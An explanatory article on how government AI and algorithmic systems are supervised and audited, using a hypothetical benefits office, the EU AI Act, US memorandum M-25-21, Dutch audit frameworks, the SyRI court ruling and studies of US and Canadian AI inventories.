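# Supervising and auditing government AI systems

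## What supervising and auditing a government AI system means

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out benefit claims for investigation, estimate whether an offender will reoffend, search for faces, answer questions from the public and draft documents. The US Internal Revenue Service alone has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to a report covered in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). Supervision means observing such a system while it is in use, with the power to intervene. An audit is a structured, evidence-based examination of the system and its use against stated criteria, usually carried out after the fact.

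An agency can be open about a system and still miss its faults. The Dutch probation service was open about using OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, but the tool's predictions had been wrong since 2018. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) traced the problem to the software.

A hypothetical benefits office helps distinguish the terms. It handles 100,000 claims a year, and one tool flags 5,000 of them for investigation. Another tool recommends approval or refusal on 10,000 applications, and a caseworker then decides each one.

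### From disclosure to accountability

Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design and data, how the system reaches an output, and where the agency uses it. The benefits office could achieve much of this with a web page describing both tools, but that wouldn't ensure that anyone read the page critically. *Transparent to whom?* argues that without a critical audience nobody can hold algorithms accountable. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford object to the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

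*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the last condition, which some scholars would drop, because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences can come from someone other than the forum. Audit offices and ombudsmen, for example, usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. If the benefits office can ignore a critical audit and no minister, court or parliament will react, the audit only provides information.

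Public buyers sometimes use the word more loosely. Abbasi (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, pairs accountability with traceability, the ability to reconstruct a decision and attribute it to people and systems. That is closer to auditability, the property of a system and its records that lets an outsider establish what the system did and why. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from transparency. Suppose the benefits office publishes the flagging tool's whole formula but keeps no record of past scores. An outsider can study the formula but can't find out why the tool flagged a particular claim last March. Now suppose the office keeps the formula secret but logs every input, software version, output and caseworker action, and gives auditors access to all of these records. An auditor can then reconstruct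 the March case, even though the public sees little.

Good records do not guarantee a good decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a tamper-resistant audit trail but acknowledges that the trail cannot by itself prevent discrimination or provide competent reviewers.

Under INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the basic standard of the world's national audit offices, an audit has at least three parties: the auditor, the body responsible for the matter, and the users of the report, such as parliament or the public. The auditor collects evidence, such as the records, and compares it with criteria, which may come from laws, standards or good practice. For the flagging tool, an auditor might check whether the law lets the office use each item of personal data (a compliance audit) or whether 5,000 investigations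 are worth their cost (a performance audit). No audit gives absolute assurance, but the auditor can give "reasonable" assurance that the tool complies in all material respects, or "limited" assurance, which means only that the auditor found nothing to suggest that it doesn't comply.

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, question, override or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a job that somebody must assign, and divides it into layers. In a benefits office, a caseworker who corrects a recommendation before the letter goes out is overseeing the system in real time. An analyst who notices refusals rising over several weeks, and gets the model retrained, oversees the system as a whole. A compliance officer enforces the legal and contractual duties.

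Sources disagree on whether the caseworker counts as an overseer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, would include anyone who actively monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, though its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reserves the term for people outside the normal chain of decision. By that definition, a caseworker who must approve every case is part of the process that needs overseeing. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but under either definition the office cannot use a caseworker's signature as proof that someone is monitoring the tool.

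All of this concerns a system already in use. Institutional oversight also covers the earlier question of whether an agency may use the system at all, and on what conditions.

### Why government is a special case

A customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can go to another shop, but a benefits claimant has no other office to try. The blog post *5 Ways Public-Sector Services are not the same as Private-Sector ones* lists this difference in choice first: people choose nearly all the private digital services they use, while most public services have to serve everyone. A benefits office therefore doesn't lose claimants when its tool is bad, so it can't notice their complaints through falling sales, as a company would, and has to learn of them some other way.

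An agency needs a legal basis for what it does to people, and in most democracies it must also give them reasons for consequential decisions, as Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. Those reasons make it possible to challenge a decision. An applicant told only that "the system recommended refusal" cannot tell whether to dispute the income figure, the household size or the office's reading of the rule. The UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration's *Ensuring transparency and accountability of artificial intelligence systems in public administration* (2025) calls for people to be able to contest decisions made using algorithms, with redress that includes judicial review. Often a company built the tool, which makes the company the provider and the office the deployer, but the applicant still challenges the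 office's decision.

OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* also counts failure to adopt AI as a risk, because agencies may miss chances to improve services. Without AI, the benefits office would still have to choose which claims to investigate, and its old method may have been worse.

### Who does the checking

Several people and bodies check a government AI system, and each sees a different part of it. In the table, the system owner is the agency official responsible for the system. The last column lists typical powers, since these differ between countries.

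| Overseer | What they examine at the benefits office | What they can typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | One application and the recommendation on it | Reject the recommendation or refer the case upwards |
| System owner | A tool's results across all cases | Change, pause or withdraw the tool |
| Internal auditor | Whether staff follow the office's own rules and the law | Report to the office's leadership |
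| Inspectorate | Whether the office does its work properly | Investigate, publish findings, press for correction |
| Data protection authority | The use of personal data | Investigate, order changes, impose fines |
| National audit office | Legality, performance and use of public money | Report to parliament |
| Court | The lawfulness of a decision or of a tool's use | Annul the decision or forbid the use |
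| Journalists and researchers | Published data, documents, claimants' experiences | Publish what they find |

The caseworker and the system owner can act the same day, but they depend on the office whose tool they are judging. Internal auditors have the same problem. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External auditors have more credibility but often arrive after a fault has done harm.

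Outside bodies can audit specific tools. The Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, gave a police algorithm called iTrechter its own section in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, an audit of the justice ministry's work in 2025. But even independent auditors may not get the evidence they need. When the US national auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined how six agencies had protected their data from the government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, it could not establish the full extent of the team's access. Agencies had withheld records, and two disputed the auditor's authority to investigate, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. That review concerned access to data, not AI, but an auditor of the flagging tool would face the same problem without the tool's logs.

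### Scores and errors at the benefits office

Suppose that 3,000 of the office's 100,000 claims contain a serious error. That share, 3%, is the base rate. The flagging tool gives every claim a score, its estimate of the probability that the claim is wrong. The office has set a threshold of 10%, and any claim at or above it goes to an investigator.

| | Serious error | Correct claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
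| Flagged | 1,200 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,800 | 93,200 | 95,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The 3,800 correct claims that the tool flags are false positives, and the 1,800 wrong claims that it misses are false negatives. A real office would not know the number of false negatives, because nobody investigates unflagged claims. It would have to estimate that number by checking a random sample of unflagged claims.

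The same table can be used to describe the tool in very different ways. The tool flags only 3.9% of correct claims (3,800 of 97,000), but 76 of every 100 flagged claims are correct, because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones. Accuracy is close to useless as a measure here, because the tool sorts 94.4% of claims correctly, while a tool that flagged nobody would manage 97%. Comparing the tool with chance is fairer. Picking 5,000 claims at random would turn up about 150 errors, and the tool finds eight times as many.

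Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 6%, for example, the tool flags 10,000 claims and catches 1,600 errors. The extra 5,000 investigations find 400 more wrong claims, but they also affect 4,600 more people whose claims were correct. Somebody has to judge whether that is worthwhile, because statistics cannot determine how bad a needless investigation is compared with a missed error. They usually make that judgement long before any claimant complains. Tech Policy Press' *Where is accountability when governments deploy AI* describes how political accountability starts once outcomes are visible, after the decisive judgements have been made in design.

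A tool is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed rates. Of the 5,000 flagged claims, 1,200 (24%) contain errors, so a calibrated tool should have given those claims an average score of about 24%. If the average were 48%, the tool would be overstating the risk by a factor of two, and an investigator who saw the scores might treat people with more suspicion than the facts support.

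AUC ("area under the curve") measures only how well the scores rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if two wrong claims score 30% and 8% and three correct ones score 12%, 5% and 2%, the wrong claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUC. The office therefore cannot tell from a supplier's AUC how many people it will send to investigators at a given threshold.

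Of the 10,000 applications, the recommendation tool suggests approving 7,000 and refusing 3,000. Suppose 200 of the approvals and 300 of the refusals are wrong. If a recommended refusal counts as a flag, the tool makes 300 false positives and 200 false negatives, an error rate of 5%. Caseworkers who accepted every recommendation would turn down 300 people entitled to the money.

### What an overseer can inspect

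How much anyone can find out about those 300 refusals depends on how the tool works. Rystrøm and colleagues sort government systems by how the systems work, and three broad kinds are enough for most purposes.

When programmers write a system's rules by hand, an auditor can trace an application through the code and compare the rules with the statute. The benefits eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way, and Rystrøm and colleagues attribute their typical failures to wrongly coded rules or to software that distorted the policy. An auditor who can read the rules may still miss problems. Thousands of rules interact in ways nobody can keep track of, and a neutral-looking rule that denies benefits after six months without work may exclude women on maternity leave, which only data on outcomes would reveal. Lawyers disagree about what counts as AI, and Bijlsma, Bex and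 colleagues look for the line between traditional statistics and AI under the EU's AI Act in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*. The EDPS analysis of human oversight covers automated decisions with or without AI, and a wrongly refused applicant needs a check just as much in either case.

Statistical models derive their rules from past cases. An auditor can read what the simpler ones have learned. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses a logistic regression, a formula that gives each variable a weight, so overseers can see which variables raise a score. Larger models, such as the neural networks behind face recognition, contain too many interacting numbers for even an expert to follow, so auditors have to test them from outside by feeding in cases and comparing the results. Auditors also need to examine the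 training data for both kinds of model, since a model can learn inequalities from past decisions.

An outside company usually trains general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, on very large collections of text. The benefits office could inspect its own instructions to the model, the documents it supplied and the logs of questions and answers. It would rarely see the training data, and it could not learn from the provider's general test results how the model handles benefits law. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners without enough testing on the relevant law, and the chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The office could not rely on the model to explain its own answers, because the explanation may not match how the model produced the answer. If the office used such a model to recommend refusals, the caseworker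 would still have to find the reasons for each refusal in the file and the law.

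## Turning laws and ethical principles into questions that can be checked

A caseworker who refuses an application must give reasons, but two auditors could read the same refusal letter and disagree about whether it contains any. Somebody has to make the general rule (the norm) more exact before the auditors can check the letter. A requirement states what this particular office and tool must do to meet the norm. A criterion makes the requirement precise enough that two auditors would usually reach the same answer. The auditors then need evidence, and a test that compares the evidence with the criterion. The table shows these steps for two norms at the benefits office.

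| Step | Duty to give reasons | Ban on indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | An authority must give reasons for a decision that affects someone's rights | A neutral-looking rule may not put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a suitable and necessary means to a legitimate aim |
| Requirement | Every refusal letter states the rule and the facts behind the refusal | The office knows how the flagging tool affects protected groups and can justify any disadvantage |
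| Criterion | A reviewer can name the rule and the decisive fact from the letter alone, and the file supports that fact | Correct claims from each group run a similar risk of a flag, or the office has shown that no less harmful version would do the job |
| Evidence | Letters, case files, caseworkers' notes, the tool's recommendations | Flags, investigation results, a random sample of unflagged claims, data on group membership |
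| Test | Review a random sample of refusals | Compare the rates, then rerun the tool without the suspect variable |

Suppose caseworkers follow the recommendation tool and refuse 3,000 applications. An auditor draws 150 of the refusal letters at random, and 12 of them (8%) fail. With a sample of this size, the true share probably lies between 5% and 14%, or roughly 140 to 400 letters. Every applicant has a right to reasons, so the law allows no failures, but an auditor who gives an opinion on the whole process has to decide in advance how many are too many.

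The wording of a criterion can decide whether a tool passes. *Understanding algorithms*, a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, describes a tool that flags a problem with an application but doesn't show officials what the problem is, because the agency wanted its officials to investigate for themselves. The tool would fail a criterion that requires an explanation with every flag. It could pass the criterion in the table, which concerns the official's reasons for the decision.

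To see how an auditor could check for indirect discrimination, suppose the flagging tool counts how often a claimant has moved house, and that members of an ethnic minority move more often than others. Of the 97,000 correct claims, 20,000 come from the minority, and the tool flags 1,600 of those (8%). It flags 2,200 of the other 77,000 (2.9%). The auditor reruns the tool without this variable, keeping the number of investigations at 5,000. The tool now flags 900 correct claims from the minority (4.5%) and 2,950 from everyone else (3.8%), and it catches 1,150 errors, down from 1,200. To keep the variable, the office would have to argue that catching 50 more errors justifies 700 more needless investigations of the minority. EU law sets no fixed number at which a gap becomes a "particular disadvantage", so a court might also have to decide whether this gap is large enough. Other measures of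 fairness could also give different results for the same tool.

The auditor can't calculate any of these rates without knowing who belongs to which group, and data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, eases this problem. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to deployers, such as the benefits office, and to other AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

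### Where the criteria come from

Auditors rarely have to work out every step from a principle to a checkable question themselves, because laws, government policies and earlier audits supply some of the steps. The AI Act divides its duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging, give deployers usable instructions and make human oversight possible. It must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and assess whether the system meets the requirements before selling it. For most public-sector uses, the provider does this assessment itself. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs. Public bodies must also assess a system's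 effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

Nobody can test for "appropriate" accuracy without a method and a target figure. The EU's AI Act leaves much of that detail to technical standards, which are late, and EU lawmakers cited the delay when they amended the Act. Most of the Act's bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the stand-alone systems are those in fields such as education, migration and access to essential services.

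Public authorities get more time for systems they already use. If the benefits office introduced its recommendation tool in 2025, the office and its supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless somebody significantly changes the tool's design after the duties start. Until the duties apply to the tool, an auditor can use the Act's high-risk duties as a standard of good practice but can't report a breach of them. Data protection and equality law apply in the meantime.

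US federal agencies have had to meet their deadline already. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, is a White House memorandum that covers "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to document seven minimum practices:

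1. Test the system before deployment. An agency that can't see the code can query the system and study its outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment and keep it up to date.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects while the system is in use.
4. Train the people who operate the system and assess their skills.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
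7. Let users and the public submit feedback, and use it.

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet these practices. The impact assessment is the easiest practice to audit, because the memorandum lists what it must contain. The agency has to compare the system's expected benefit with that of its existing process, describe the data and the effects on privacy and civil rights, estimate costs, and schedule reassessments. Someone who wasn't involved in the development reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. An auditor can easily check for the signature, but it is weak evidence that the official understood the risk. The reviewer also works for the same agency, so the review isn't fully independent.

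The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum also lets agencies avoid its requirements in several ways. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", although the agency must report the waiver and publish a summary where the law allows. Software that follows only human-written rules doesn't count as AI, so a federal benefits system built like Florida's eligibility platform would not be covered. The memorandum also gives the public no rights, so a claimant could not sue an agency for skipping the impact assessment.

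*Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework from the US Government Accountability Office, gives auditors practical steps to follow, which neither the Act nor the memorandum does. It has 31 key practices under four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring), with questions and audit procedures. For example, to check whether a system has clear goals, the auditor collects the agency's plans and judges whether the goals are specific and measurable, and interviews managers, developers, civil liberties advocates and users to find out whether they understand them. The agency still chooses most of the numbers, including how much drift (change in the data or the model's performance) it will accept, so a lax agency could set itself easy targets and meet them. The list of key practices also omits appeals, which the White House memorandum includes.

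The Dutch framework has five perspectives: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT general controls, and ethics, which runs through the other four. IT general controls are ordinary safeguards such as access rights, back-ups and change management. The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote the framework for everything from simple decision rules to machine learning, so, unlike M-25-21, it can be used to audit a system that only applies hand-written rules. The auditors took most of the criteria from existing sources, including data protection law and standards for IT management and security. Their published reading list, *Bronnen*, also includes a British audit framework for reviewing models.

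The auditors tried the framework on a decision tree for checking applications, a system for detecting unusual objects and a facial recognition system for entry to a site or building. They found the risks "fairly generic", although officials at three ministries had said that generic standards would not work for algorithms. All three systems met the privacy requirements more or less fully, but the owners of two could not prove that they had adequate IT controls. One reason was that outside organisations managed the software, and officials had assumed that those organisations had the controls.

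The Netherlands Court of Audit could not establish whether one of the three systems observed the ethical principles, including fairness, because the agency had not stored the data, for privacy reasons. An office that adopts norms for both privacy and fairness has to settle this conflict between privacy and auditing before the tool runs, for instance by keeping a protected sample that only auditors may open.

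In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The framework's five perspectives do not include whether an agency needs an algorithm at all. The privacy perspective comes closest, because it covers the legal basis for using personal data and the rule against using more of it than necessary.

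### SyRI and the cost of being impossible to check

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit and tax fraud by linking records from different public bodies. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data. A risk model gave people points for each indicator that applied to them, with more points for rarer indicators, and anyone who scored below a cut-off was excluded. The rest could become the subject of a "risk report", which the ministry could keep for up to two years, and nobody had to tell them about it.

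Civil society groups challenged the SyRI legislation in court, and in February 2020 The Hague District Court held that it breached the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

The government told the judges that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records, and that inspectors had validated its models. But it would not disclose the model or the indicators, because people might adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not assess whether the government's description was correct. They also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report about them.

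The Hague District Court agreed that fraud was a pressing problem and did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. However, the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the system would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. They could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. The groups that sued didn't have to prove that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, because the court counted the missing evidence against the legislation itself.

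The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of other legal safeguards to make up for it, so publishing the whole model was not the only possible remedy. Each participating body had judged the need for its own data, and no independent body had reviewed a whole project in advance. A national steering group gave non-binding advice, but its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. A secret model might therefore be lawful with a strong independent reviewer, although the judges did not spell out what would have been enough.

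The SyRI case holds a lesson beyond machine learning in tax administration, the focus of a commentary from the University of Antwerp. The judges assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, so an ordinary decision tree that nobody could verify was enough for them to strike down the legislation. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow this first-instance ruling, but it gives any government drafting such a law a practical reason to provide for inspection from the start.

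### Can an audit approve a system that serves the wrong purpose?

An auditor who checks whether a system meets its goals can end up approving a system with a bad goal. If the Dutch government had opened its model to inspection and the model had proved accurate, an audit might have approved a system that its critics believed should never have existed.

A health-care algorithm in the United States shows how easily this could happen. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by their predicted medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for about 50,000 patients at a large hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so an audit of cost predictions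 would have found little wrong. But less money is spent on Black patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, they had 26% more chronic conditions. Correcting for this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers found the fault by comparing what the algorithm predicted with what the programme was for, and auditors can do the same. Suppose a minister defends the benefits office's flagging tool as a way to catch fraud. An auditor sorts the 1,200 errors it found into 300 frauds, 700 honest mistakes and 200 cases in which the office had underpaid the claimant. The office therefore carries out about 17 investigations for every fraud it finds. The tool might still be worth keeping as a way to correct claims,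 but that is a different purpose and needs its own justification. A reminder letter might prevent many of the honest mistakes without an investigator asking about anyone's private life.

European courts call this kind of reasoning a test of necessity and proportionality. They examine whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion. Auditors can collect evidence on each of these points, and some existing frameworks include such checks. Under GAO's procedures, auditors determine whether an AI system works better than the agency's conventional approach, including whether it is more ethical and equitable. The Dutch interior ministry commissioned a human rights assessment for algorithms from Utrecht University, and *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis et al.,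 2026) is its second version.

The comparison can also favour the algorithm. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported that new risks arose when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets. Staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The objection is right about narrow audits of accuracy but not about audits in general. Part of it still applies to broader audits, because auditors and courts are more willing to question a government's methods than its aims. The groups that challenged SyRI argued that its projects had not produced results. The Hague District Court replied that the state did not have to establish in advance that the system was effective to show a pressing social need, and it left the legislature some room to decide what was necessary. In Britain, the National Audit Act 1983 does not entitle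 the national auditor to question the merits of a department's policy objectives. An auditor there could report that a tool finds mostly honest mistakes, but ministers and parliament decide whether the government should pursue benefit fraud harder than tax evasion.

### Norms that resist measurement

Some norms lose most of their meaning when they are turned into questions an auditor can check. Respect for human autonomy is one of the four ethical themes in the Dutch framework. When the Netherlands Court of Audit tried the framework out on three algorithms, it noted that none of them took decisions automatically. An auditor can check this, but it covers only a small part of autonomy, because an official may take every decision and still treat claimants as suspects. To assess an agency's commitment to its values, GAO has auditors read mission statements and policies and interview staff and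 civil liberties advocates. This can show that an agency has adopted values and that people inside it know them, but not that a claimant has good reason to trust the office.

Dignity is similar. An auditor can count home visits, late-night phone calls and complaints, but a low number of complaints may only mean that people were too intimidated to complain. Claimants know best whether an investigation humiliated them, so the office has to ask them. Someone then has to decide whether the benefit of the investigations excuses any humiliation they caused.

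An auditor can supply the figures needed to judge proportionality or choose a threshold, but someone else has to weigh them, such as the 50 extra errors against the 700 extra investigations of a minority. Parliament can settle part of this in advance by deciding which data the office may use and for what. A court can decide whether the balance was lawful. Within those limits, the agency's leadership has to choose, and for a US federal agency the final step is the signature that M-25-21 requires. A caseworker has to judge situations that the general rules don't cover, such as a claimant who missed a deadline because of a death in the family.

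An auditor who can't make these judgements can still check how somebody else made them. For the benefits office's 10% threshold, the auditor would find out who chose it, whether that person had the authority to choose it, and whether they knew that about three-quarters of flagged claims would turn out to be correct.

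## Listing a government's AI systems and deciding which need close oversight

An agency can check only the AI systems it knows it has, so it keeps an inventory, or register, which is a structured and usually public list of them. It also has to classify each system by how seriously the system could affect people, because laws and policies attach most of their duties to the top category. In the US federal government, for example, only high-impact systems have to meet the minimum practices in M-25-21.

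Suppose a benefits office has 40 tools, ten of which can seriously affect claimants. Staff leave two of the ten off the inventory because they came as part of a case-management package. They list the other eight but place two of those in the lower-risk category, reasoning that a caseworker always makes the final decision. An auditor who samples only from the higher-risk category, which holds the remaining six, may find that every tool there has an impact assessment, a monitoring plan and an appeal process. The office can then report full compliance, although nobody has checked four of the ten tools.

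Putting a low-risk tool in the top category does less harm than putting a high-risk tool in the lower one. If staff put a harmless scheduling tool in the top category, whoever fills in the extra forms will probably notice. A high-risk tool in the lower category doesn't need those forms, so the mistake can last for years. To find such mistakes, the office has to check a random sample of its lower-category tools, just as it has to sample unflagged claims. Sampling won't find a system that an agency never listed because it didn't regard the system as AI. The Dutch probation service, for example, didn't regard OxRec as AI.

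Agencies usually classify their own systems. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that each public body is responsible for classifying its systems correctly. The body that would have to carry out the extra duties therefore decides whether they apply.

### Three releases of the US inventory

The US federal inventory had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, followed individual systems through the three releases to see how agencies' accounts of them changed. (A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped clean and written over, leaving traces of the old text.)

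The researchers first had to work out which entries described the same system. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and agencies often renamed their systems. Within each agency, the researchers paired entries if their titles were the same or one title began with the other. They gave the remaining entries a similarity score between 0 and 1, weighted 72% on the title, 20% on the description and 8% on the bureau. They then used an algorithm to find the best match for each entry, and Das reviewed the most promising pairs by hand. Of 186 such pairs from 2024 and 2025, Das accepted 170, including "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90". Das rejected the other 16, including a pairing of "Climate Change Assessment Tool" with "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

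Matching entries across years produced 1,332 links between 2024 and 2025, and 150 systems that the researchers could follow through all three years. About 800 of the 2024 entries have no match in 2025. Some of those systems may have ended, but others may have continued under a new name or been merged into another entry. The method's error rate is unknown because there is no list of correct matches to test it against.

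In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the linked systems as affecting people's rights, their safety or both. The Office of Management and Budget then merged these categories into a single "high-impact" category, defined by the same kinds of effects. In 2025, agencies labeled 228 of the 272 systems high-impact, but not the other 44 (16%). Of the 1,045 systems that agencies had put in neither category in 2024, only 13 became high-impact.

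Agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for the 44 systems. They labelled 16 of them "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which required them to explain the change. They labelled the other 28 "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of those. Some of the changes may have been right, since an agency could have been too cautious in 2024 or could have narrowed what a system does. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether an agency was correcting a label or avoiding the requirements.

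The written explanations were often unhelpful. Agencies explained a "presumed, but not" label in 109 entries of the 2025 inventory, but used only 69 different texts. All 32 Department of Justice entries contained the same sentence, which repeated the official definition of high-impact AI and said the system didn't meet it. One of these entries was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department moved out of the rights-impacting category even though it described the system's outputs identically in both years. In several entries, the Department of Energy wrote that nobody had determined the impact yet, which is a reason to postpone the classification rather than choose the lower one.

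Homeland Security gave a more specific reason for one of its systems, which was that staff could use the results only as investigative leads. But a lead still determines whom an officer looks at. Agencies also disagreed about PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending and appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

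### Blanks, deleted questions and office tools

The questions also changed, with 10 fields per entry in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. In 2024 agencies had to state whether a rights- or safety-impacting system could take a significant decision or action without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were "no". The 2025 questionnaire dropped this question and added one about training for operators of high-impact systems. Agencies reported established training for only 18.1% of these systems.

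Agencies also left required answers blank. Of the high-impact systems in use in 2025, 102 (44.9%) had no answer on potential impacts. The Department of Veterans Affairs was responsible for 94 of the 102, so the problem was mostly in one department. These counts come from the consolidated file as of April 2026. Das and colleagues cite press reports that the department later completed its answers for most systems and moved the others to categories that did not require answers.

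A newer entry can be less complete than an older one, as with the same department's Care Assessment Needs Score. In 2024 the department described the patient data behind the score and listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the variables. In 2025 it left those fields blank, with no sign that the system had changed. Overall, though, agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025 than in 2024. The Department of Justice, for example, left the question about personal information blank for every system that required an answer in 2024, but answered it for all of them in 2025.

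Common office products have almost disappeared from the main federal inventory. In 2025 agencies reported them in a separate file, answering yes or no to whether they used commercial AI for each of 20 tasks, such as summarising long reports. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but none had to state which staff used it, on what data or with what checks. Office assistants raise their own oversight problems, and overseers can no longer use the inventory to find where within an agency they are used.

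The researchers worked only from what agencies published, so they couldn't verify whether staff had been trained, either when an agency left that question blank or when it answered confidently. They also closely read only the entries for systems with the heaviest reporting duties, so their findings on explanations and oversight may not hold for the lower-impact majority. The count of 44 is more reliable because it depends only on the agencies' own labels and on matching two entries correctly.

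### Canada's register and its scored assessment

Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 organisations, in a government with more than 200 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry for *Bureaucratic Silences* and found that 86% of the systems were for government employees, not the public. Departments wrote at length about efficiency and technical capabilities, but rarely about training or what staff should do when a system might be wrong.

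The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for instance, flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag. Critics have raised concerns for years about Chinook, a tool immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications. It does not appear in the register by name, though the department may have listed it under another description. As with the US research, Das and colleagues could study only what the Canadian government had written down, and their coding of the texts involved judgement.

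Canada also has a more exact way to classify systems than a yes-or-no label. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk give a raw score of up to 169 points, and 41 questions about consultation and safeguards give a mitigation score of up to 77. If the mitigation score is at least 62 (80% of the maximum), the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels: I (up to 25%), II (26–50%), III (51–75%) or IV (76–100%). Higher levels require stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

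Suppose the benefits office used this method for its recommendation tool and arrived at a raw score of 90.

| Situation | Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| One more point for safeguards | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| Two answers unknown, four points each | 82 | 61 | 82 | 49% | II |

A single point for safeguards, such as a documented process that the office didn't have before, moves the tool from high to moderate impact. Not knowing an answer can also lower the impact level, because departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know. An office whose supplier won't explain how the tool works could therefore end up with a lower level than one whose supplier does.

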